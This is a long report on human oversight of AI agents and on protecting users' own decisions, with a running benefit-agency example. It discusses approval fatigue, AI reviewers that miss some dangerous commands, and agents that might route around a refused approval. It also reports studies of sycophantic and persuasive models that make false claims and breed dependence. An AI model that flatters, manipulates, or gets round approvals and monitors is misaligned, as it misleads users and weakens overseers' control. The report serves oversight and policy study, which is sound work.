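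Human approval makes sense for actions that are irreversible, costly or likely to affect other people. A letter to a man's employer costs almost nothing, but it warrants approval if it reveals that he has applied for help with his rent. The deployer can reduce the number of actions that need approval by making more of them reversible. If an agency holds outgoing letters until five o'clock and archives deleted files for thirty days, its staff have time to stop a wrong letter or recover a file.

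A request for approval must also describe the effect of the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that looks routine but authorises whatever code is hidden in a script. The prompt "Send letter 14?" is also inadequate, because the caseworker needs to know that the letter would tell a named employer about a benefit application and that it relies on a merger of two files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, adds that people should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise an agent refused permission to write to the employer might try to telephone instead.

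Logs are useful for oversight only if they connect actions to one another. A list of 200 timestamps will not help much, but if each entry lists the records that the action used, the caseworker can trace the letter back to action 12 and find everything else that the merger affected. Someone also has to read the logs, and only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did.

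Agents can also stop by themselves when a task is unclear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that mistakes two men for the same person has no uncertainty to report, so the deployer also needs fixed triggers for stopping it, such as mismatched dates of birth, a spending limit or a maximum number of changed files. Many organisations keep runs short for now. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

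The control that halts an agent should work from outside the agent, by cutting off its access to other systems, and should also halt any agents it has started. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At one action every six seconds, the rent agent would take five more actions in that time.

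Halting the agent does not undo its earlier actions. To undo the merger, the agency has to restore both men's files from the copies and then correct each later entry that relied on the merged one. Restoring the files cannot undo a letter that has already gone out. The agency can only apologise to the man and tell the employer that the letter was a mistake, which is why the letter needed approval before it was sent.

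### Guidance from Singapore and the European Commission

Singapore's minister for digital development presented a governance framework for AI agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, dates from 20 May and takes account of comments from more than sixty companies.

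Under the framework, organisations should limit risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. The framework separates the range of actions an agent can take from its autonomy, meaning its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. This distinction is useful to deployers because an agent that follows a strict script but can make payments may need closer oversight than one that plans freely but can only read data.

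IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, or when something fails. At the fourth, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The fourth level would not qualify as human-on-the-loop under the 2019 guidelines, because nobody has to monitor the system while it runs.

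The framework accepts that continuous oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It therefore recommends human approval at checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits to check whether the oversight still works. The May version also recommends that organisations monitor override rates and response times.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose should be assessed as one system. Suppose the rent agency divides the work among three agents, one that collects records, one that calculates household income and one that drafts refusals. Together they help decide who gets a public benefit, even though each might look like a minor clerical tool. If the final guidelines keep this approach, the provider must ensure that people can effectively oversee the whole chain. Letting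 a caseworker stop only the drafting agent would not be enough, because the other two would continue to change the records.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the data comes from coding agents, and the largest datasets come from Anthropic, which sells one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This proves little by itself, since most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. But when Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but they are also easier to understand, and rejecting a bad plan prevents all the actions that would have followed from it.

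Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the testers saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reading them.

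The testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why an automated reviewer would replace most of these requests by default. But independent research found a similar pattern. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. People who carefully check what an agent produces may therefore still pay little attention to what it does along the way, such as reading a file of passwords.

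Warnings seem unlikely to make people review agents' actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected a comparison of the code before and after each change were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without close review. Such a comparison gives people something concrete to check, but the survey cannot show that using one made these developers more careful.

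Many users avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience. Anthropic found in February 2026 that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in Claude Code about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40% of sessions.

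People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible but only partly reassuring, because many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or excessive (17%). Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with more safeguards.

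Monitoring also fails when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified the fault when it made a check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault and misread it. The merged file at the rent agency has this kind of silent fault, because every field in it contains a valid entry.

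### Asking 200 times or eight times

Suppose eight of the rent agent's 200 actions cannot be undone: seven letters and one permanent deletion. In every run, one of the letters, the one to the employer, is a mistake. A caseworker who reads the request properly catches the mistake 70% of the time, and one who clicks through catches it 10% of the time. These figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Time per request | Caseworker's time per run | Wrong letters sent in 100 runs |
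|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks 200 times and she reads every request | 30 seconds | 100 minutes | 30 |
| The agent asks 200 times and she clicks through | 5 seconds | 17 minutes | 90 |
| The agent asks eight times and she reads every request | 3 minutes | 24 minutes | 30 |

The agency may plan for the first arrangement but will probably get the second, since few people would spend 100 minutes approving 20 minutes of work. With eight requests, the caseworker can spend six times as long on each and still finish in about a quarter of the time.

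The other 192 actions go ahead without her. If four of them are wrong and each takes ten minutes to find in the log and reverse, that adds 40 minutes, for a total of 64. The merger is one of these four, and the wrong letter depends on it. If the request omits the merger, she may spend her three minutes confirming that the letter agrees with the wrong file, and the 70% would be far too optimistic.

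The result also depends on a complete list of irreversible actions. Yan tested a language model that classified agents' tools by their consequences, so that a user's rules could apply to them. In a simulation, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. At that rate, about one of the rent agent's eight irreversible actions would go ahead without a request. At an agency with a dozen tools, one person can classify them all in an afternoon, starting with anything that sends, pays or deletes.

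Eight may also be high. Anthropic's February study, in which a model classified about a million actions, estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, or one or two in 200. But nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. An agent that writes to members of the public will take more irreversible actions.

People do not necessarily read requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to review all 18 actions blocked about 60% of these seven. A second group reviewed only ten actions, because a model had approved the other eight, and this group blocked about 54%.

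A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 40% of excessive actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Some of this group joined later without random assignment, so the comparison is imperfect. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

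Cutting requests from 18 to ten is a small reduction compared with cutting them from 200 to eight, and nobody in the experiment had time to become as tired as Anthropic's testers. Still, the agency should measure the 70% before relying on it. It could also replace some requests with firm rules. If the agent never has a good reason to contact employers, a ban protects applicants better than asking a busy caseworker, who will probably say yes.

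### Whether supervision by another AI system counts

The automated reviewer that Anthropic made the default is an AI system. It examines each action before Claude Code carries it out, lets safe ones through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to approve actions again. In a test on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers, the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Its performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

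Supporters of automated supervision can argue that oversight is meant to prevent harm, and that a reviewer that catches six times as many dangerous commands as a tired person does this better. Adding the person back would have helped little in the experiment, since the testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that safeguards can keep up as models become more capable.

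The opposing view is that an AI reviewer cannot be the overseer. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that technology may support, which makes an AI reviewer a tool for the overseer, like the alarm in a control room. The distinction matters in practice because somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable to tell an employer about a benefit application, and a reviewer designed to block destructive commands may let a polite letter through. The man also needs a person who is accountable for the mistake.

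Two AI systems may also miss the same error. If the agent and its reviewer both read the merged file, both will probably accept the combined income. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists as an open research question which kinds of independence between an agent and its checker reduce such shared failures. The paper also proposes testing agents from the perspective of people who never delegated anything to them, such as the two men with the same name. The agent's user and the reviewer's maker may not have considered these men's interests.

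AI supervisors also differ in quality. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compared five of them over 87 runs in which they watched other agents. The two that prevented the most damage also reasoned the most at each checkpoint, and one of them was a small model that anyone can download. Another supervisor raised false alarms in 8 of the 25 runs that were going well. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor's statement that "AI monitors the agent."

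European law is closer to the second view, since Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight by people. For a significant decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, a second AI system does not count toward meaningful human involvement, however accurate it is. If one agent refuses the man's application and another approves the refusal, the decision is still solely automated.

The two sides disagree more about terminology than about design. An AI reviewer can reasonably count as part of human oversight if people set its rules, check what it blocks and a sample of what it allows, and can overrule it or switch it off. Without such people, the deployer has an automated safeguard, possibly a very good one, but no human oversight. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when they involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

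At the rent agency, an AI reviewer could check all 200 actions against the original records rather than the agent's own notes, so it might notice the two dates of birth. The caseworker would decide on the seven letters and the deletion. Each week a colleague could read fifty randomly chosen actions that the reviewer had let through. The head of the agency would need those results to decide whether the agent should keep its access.

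## Protecting the agency of people who use AI for their own decisions

The man whose rent claim the agency refused asks a chatbot whether he should appeal. No caseworker reads the answer before he does. If it is wrong, flatters him or discourages him from making a good appeal, only he could notice, and he asked because he did not know the answer himself. People who confide in a companion app or let a recommender pick their news are in the same position. Their protection has to come from product design and from the law on what providers may offer.

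The agency questions in the 2020 checklist by the High-Level Expert Group on AI cover such products. Slightly condensed, they are:

- Could people be unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI system, or whether an algorithm produced the advice they get?
- Could they come to rely on the system too much?
- Could it interfere with their decisions in some other way that nobody intended?
- Does it simulate social interaction?
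- Could it create attachment, encourage addictive behaviour or manipulate people?

For most of these risks, the checklist then includes a question about whether the provider has taken measures against them. A warning that every user dismisses would count as a measure, so a provider could answer yes to every such question without protecting anyone. Asking how the product affects its users is more useful, and researchers now have experimental evidence on several of these risks.

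### Knowing that it is AI

People judge advice partly by who gives it. They discount a salesman's advice because they know he earns a commission, but a text message gives no such clue. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A voter who mistakes such a program for a neighbour will give its opinions as much weight as a neighbour's.

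Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design conversational systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Disclosure is easy, but it solves only this problem. Participants in the flattery experiments described below knew they were talking to AI, and it influenced them anyway. The checklist also covers the origin of advice, which a label on the chatbot does not reveal. The man knows he is using a chatbot, but may not know that the law firm it recommends paid to appear there.

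### Persuasion

Researchers can measure political persuasion fairly easily by asking people for their views before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each participant in the treatment groups talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, participants moved about 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

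The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Extra training for persuasiveness raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. A campaign would therefore not need a large company's help.

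Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. In the settings the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

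Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in stated opinion. Whether anyone lost self-determination has to be inferred from how their opinion changed. A woman who hears ten accurate arguments for a new railway and changes her mind has used her own judgement. If six of the arguments were false, she has based her decision on false claims, and she could hardly have checked 22 claims in nine minutes. Outside an experiment, she might have stopped listening, since the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have such long political conversations.

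Users cannot rely on their skill in argument to protect them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. A chatbot can also steer users without lying. If the rent agency supplied the chatbot and told it to reduce appeals, the chatbot could truthfully explain that appeals take months and often fail, and leave out that a copy of the flatmate's tenancy agreement might settle the matter.

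### Flattery

A chatbot can mislead people by agreeing with them, even if no one intends it to. Researchers call this sycophancy. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the models learn to agree.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models found the poster not at fault in 51% of cases.

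In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who used the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering model mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the effect. The version published in *Science* in 2026 adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

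The researchers recorded what people thought and intended immediately after one conversation, and did not check whether they had apologised a week later. Still, this evidence bears more directly on self-determination than the political experiments do. People often ask for advice because they want an outside view, and a flattering model repeats their own view in what looks like independent support. It might tell the rent claimant that the agency is obviously persecuting him, and he might send an angry letter when a tenancy agreement would have helped more.

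### Attachment and dependence

A chatbot is available at any hour and never needs comforting in return, so people who get used to one may start to find conversations with friends hard work. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a three-week study of 1,364 adults in the United States. Participants held 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI system, or had no such conversations.

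By the end, people in the flattering group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from family and close friends. They rated their satisfaction with their social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with others or feel less understood by them. These effects are small, and the researchers had chosen topics on which flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship. Nobody knows whether the effects grow over years of use. The researchers found no sign that the effects were limited to people with few friends, so a provider could not address them by protecting only its most isolated users.

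Letting people choose an AI's personality would probably not help much. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

Evidence on dependence is weaker. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial in which Fang and colleagues found that the type of chatbot use they assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

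In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, existing measures of AI dependence did not match participants' own reports of dependence well. How often people used a chatbot, and how this changed over time, seemed more informative than how long their sessions lasted. Providers of chatbots and recommenders already have this data, so they could look for people who open the app far more often than they did six months ago and ask them whether they are happy about it.

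### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examined 1.5 million of consumers' conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, rather than experiments in situations designed by researchers. The researchers define an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values.

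A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly counted conversations that could have this effect. They separately looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user who sent a message the AI had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me".

| Type | What happens | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
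| Distorted value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user lets the AI decide or script personal matters | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in the first row. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1% in software development. A provider that reports one average for its whole product will therefore understate the risk in personal conversations, because the average includes requests for code.

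The figures in the last column are probably too low, because people may regret a message days later without telling the chatbot, and most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. The classification is also fairly rough. Another Claude model did the rating, and it came within one step of a human's rating on a four-step scale more than 95% of the time, so it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones.

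Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to others. Like the experiments on flattery, this is a reason to distrust satisfaction scores, especially if the provider also trains its models on those ratings.

### What the AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits manipulation only when several conditions are met together. The companion chatbot that answers every goodbye with a plea to stay shows how demanding they are:

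| Condition | The companion chatbot |
|---|---|
| Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | The provider offers it to the public |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, if the provider trained it to make users feel guilty |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful for ten extra minutes, more plausible if users stay up most nights |
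| People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | The provider could find out by removing the pleas for half of its users |
| This causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to | A lost evening is not enough, but a lost job or a breakdown could be |

An authority does not have to prove that the provider meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is sufficient. According to the Act's recitals, the harm may also build up over time. It is less clear whether flattery counts as a "purposefully" manipulative technique when a model has learned it from users' ratings and nobody asked for it.

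Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must again materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but it need not use a manipulative technique or impair an informed decision. A lending app that finds people in rent arrears and presses ruinous loans on them could fall under this ban even if it states every term correctly. Loneliness is harder to fit under the ban because anybody can be lonely, whereas the recitals' examples of a specific situation are people in extreme poverty and minorities.

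Ordinary persuasion falls outside both bans because it leaves people able to weigh what they hear. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices distinguish manipulation from persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Under the recitals, common, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. A chatbot that says it speaks for a political party and argues for the party's housing policy is therefore allowed. If it used six false claims, someone could call the technique deceptive, but a ten-point change of opinion is not yet a decision and would rarely cause significant harm.

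Providers that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But most of the effects in the experiments are too small or too hard to prove in an individual case for the bans to apply, so users depend largely on how providers design their products.

### Designing for the user's own decision

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. For each kind, one language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another scored the replies by deducting points for specified faults.

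| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out something essential | 24% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | States an odd preference, such as for palindromes, that conflicts with a benefit like money | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 40% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39% |
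| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes that the model become a partner or personal adviser | 33% |

The tests cover single replies in English, and the newest models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about today's products. They also don't measure how the replies affect people. The variation among models is more informative. Several of the newest models scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. On social boundaries, Anthropic's models fell from about 90% to between 12% and 24% within one generation. A provider can evidently change these behaviours, perhaps without meaning to, and should retest them after every update.

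For the man with the refusal letter, a good assistant would first ask about his aims and the relevant facts. It needs to know whether he and the woman in the flat share their finances, because that determines whether the agency's reason is sound. It does not need to ask how he feels about the agency, and a long questionnaire would drive him away. If the assistant remembers from an earlier conversation that he dislikes paperwork, it should tell him that it has taken this into account, so that he can say if the rent matters more to him.

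The assistant should then set out his options, such as a formal appeal, a request for an informal review or a new application, with the deadline and the main reason for and against each. A few claims with links to the agency's own rules are better than twenty without links, because he can check them. The assistant can say which option it would choose and why, but it should not send the appeal until he has read and approved it. Reviewing the appeal takes him a few minutes and protects him against a letter he would not have written himself.

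Some people also want to learn how to do the task themselves. The assistant could offer to explain how to read a refusal letter, which would help the man with the next one. It makes more sense to offer this than to impose it, since he may not want to become an expert on housing benefit. In a product for students, the assistant should teach by default, because a student who gets the finished answer misses the point of the exercise.

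Leaving an AI service should be as easy as joining it. Users should be able to take their data with them, delete what the assistant remembers and close the account in a couple of steps. When a user says goodnight, a companion chatbot should say goodnight and let the conversation end. A recommender should stop at the time the viewer chose. For the man, being able to leave also means being given the address of a free advice centre without having to ask.

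### What developers have committed to

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists five values: human agency, faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the document. A model comparing job offers may use a priority the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes this assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

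OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully live up to its Model Spec. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the old and new versions. Mowshowitz welcomed the values but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases. Some years of practice measuring compliance should help. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes a set of difficult prompts that test how well models follow each principle. A company that buys access to a model could ask for the results on human agency.

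Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains similar commitments. It says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and should not encourage them to rely on Claude or keep talking to it when this does not serve their interests. Anthropic accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as getting help with code they don't want to write themselves. Both documents describe intentions, and the companies can rewrite them at any time.

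### When the user just wants an answer

These protections can become tiresome. Somebody who asks which of two phones to buy does not want help clarifying her values, and an exhausted carer who asks an assistant to plan the week's meals has sensibly decided to delegate. An assistant that keeps handing such questions back to protect people's agency treats adults like pupils.

The scoring in HumanAgencyBench partly supports this objection. In the tests on important decisions, the imaginary users explain why they want the model to decide, citing reasons such as stress. The typical reply expresses hesitation and then recommends something, and it loses points for doing so, though a sensible friend might answer the same way. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, and they advise against trying to maximise the scores.

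Delegating can also serve self-determination, as it does for the woman with the robotic arm. Sharma and colleagues do not count deference as disempowering in itself, but judge it by whether the outcome fits the person's own values. A woman who lets software fill in her tax return gives up very little, but if she lets it write to her sister after a quarrel, the letter may contain things she does not mean.

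Defenders of agency can also point out that a chatbot partly shapes what people want from it at a given moment. Most participants preferred flattery when given the choice, and some users regretted the AI's messages as soon as they sent them. The objector can fairly answer that people regret plenty of things they do without AI, and that regret does not entitle a company to make their choices for them. But the chance of regret does justify a warning, as in OpenAI's example of an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but must not treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

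Deciding what an AI system should do is harder when people have asked for protection against themselves. Mowshowitz discusses a user who tells the assistant not to let her order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rules, the model checks with her first, but places the order if she explicitly overrides her earlier instruction. Mowshowitz would let people make such instructions harder to undo. That seems right for a rule that the user made herself and can still cancel the next day, but wrong for one that the provider made for her.

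People in serious difficulty are another hard case. About one in 300 conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied showed signs of severe vulnerability, and some users asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. Refusing to answer would be cruel, but answering forty such questions a day may leave the person less able to manage alone. An assistant can answer and suggest someone who could help, but nobody has yet shown how well this works.

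For most requests, the assistant can answer directly and still leave the decision to the person. If the man writes that he is tired and just wants to know what to do, the assistant can tell him to appeal before the deadline and enclose the tenancy agreement, but add that the agency may be right if he and the woman share their finances. This advice fits in one sentence and still shows him what would change the answer.

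## Giving affected people a way to contest a decision

If the man encloses the tenancy agreement with his appeal, he gives the agency a fact it has never had. Its records show a shared address but not who rents which room. A caseworker with plenty of time and full authority could have studied his file and found no mistake, because overseers can check a recommendation only against the evidence they hold.

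They also work for the organisation whose decision is in dispute. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that people must rely on whatever human review the organisation provides and cannot influence its quality. A conscientious caseworker might telephone the man and ask about the woman at his address, but his chance to be heard should not depend on the caseworker's initiative. Appeals cannot replace oversight either, because they leave the person harmed by an error to find it.

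### Notice and explanation

The man's refusal letter does not mention the AI system. A privacy policy stating that the agency "may use automated tools" would hardly be better, since it would not tell him whether the agency used one on his claim. On a narrow reading, the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automation only when a decision is solely automated, so a company that adds a human reviewer may decide that it need not say anything. Levitina notes that people then cannot exercise their rights, and breaches become practically impossible to detect. She proposes telling people in every case about the automation and how much a human contributed. The agency could do this in two sentences: "Our computer system compared your form with the housing register and recommended refusal. A caseworker then made the decision."

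An explanation can be accurate and still be inadequate because it doesn't tell the person what to contest. If an agency refuses a man's claim because of "undeclared household income", that could refer to his savings, an old job or the income of a woman who lives at his address. It would be more useful for the agency to explain that the register lists another adult at his address, that it therefore treated them as a couple, and that he would qualify if they are not one. He would then know which document to send.

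The leading judgment on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave her showed very good credit standing and said that certain socio-demographic data had been given "equal weighting". An Austrian court held in October 2019 that the agency had not properly explained the score. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had given her no further information.

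The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, because without one they could not effectively give their view or contest the decision. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

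That last suggestion is useful, but a company can choose to disclose the difference that suits it. The logistics company could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that two more years of experience would have put her in the top 100, and leave out that a career break to raise children lowered her score by just as much. She can do nothing about her lack of experience, but the penalty for the career break might be grounds for a discrimination claim. An explanation should therefore begin with the factors that most affected the decision.

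Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, welcomes this as a first step but notes that consumers still have no direct right to the protected details. The woman also waited more than five years after the Austrian ruling for the judgment, and the case then went back to Vienna.

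### A hearing and a fresh review

A person contesting a decision may find that the appeal form has no place for their objection. If the only options are "my income is wrong" and "my address is wrong", they can't report that both are correct but the system drew the wrong conclusion from them. The form needs an open text field and a way to attach documents, and the agency should accept the same information by telephone or in person.

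The agency could also send him the proposed refusal before it decides and allow 14 days for a reply, which would settle many misunderstandings without an appeal. This would not amount to a review of the decision, because the agency could file his letter and leave the refusal in place without reconsidering it. The British regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), deals separately with letting people make representations, human intervention and contesting a decision.

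A review has little value if the reviewer starts from the earlier refusal. The reviewer should therefore be someone who did not make the first decision, preferably from another team, and should read the man's letter and tenancy agreement before seeing what the system and the caseworker concluded. Running the system again on the same records would produce the same recommendation. Reviewers need the same authority and time as any other overseer.

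### Correction and remedy

Suppose the reviewer grants the claim but changes nothing else. A year later the man applies to renew, the system finds the same shared address, and he receives the same refusal. The GDPR gives him a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but the address was accurate. The agency has to record that he and his flatmate are not a couple and make sure the system uses this information. It should also look for other flatmates whom the system has treated as couples, including those who never appealed.

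Remedies tend to come too late, and back payments do not cover the interest on money the man borrowed in the meantime. The agency could make provisional payments to people who appeal. If 100 people appeal over €400 a month and each review takes two months, this would cost €80,000. If 60 of them win, the agency owed €48,000 of that anyway, so only €32,000 is at risk. Part of that would be hard to recover, but the agency could reduce the amount at risk by reviewing appeals faster.

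### Which laws give these rights

European law covers the steps unevenly:

| Step | GDPR, for solely automated decisions | AI Act, for most high-risk uses in Annex III | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | When the organisation collects the data, or soon after if the data comes from elsewhere | The deployer must tell people that it uses the system on them | By the first working day, and before recruitment starts |
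| Explanation | How the system actually used the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Any decision that a system took or supported |
| Own view | Yes | No separate right | A contact person must be available to discuss the facts |
| Review | Human intervention and a right to contest | No separate right | A written reply within two weeks |
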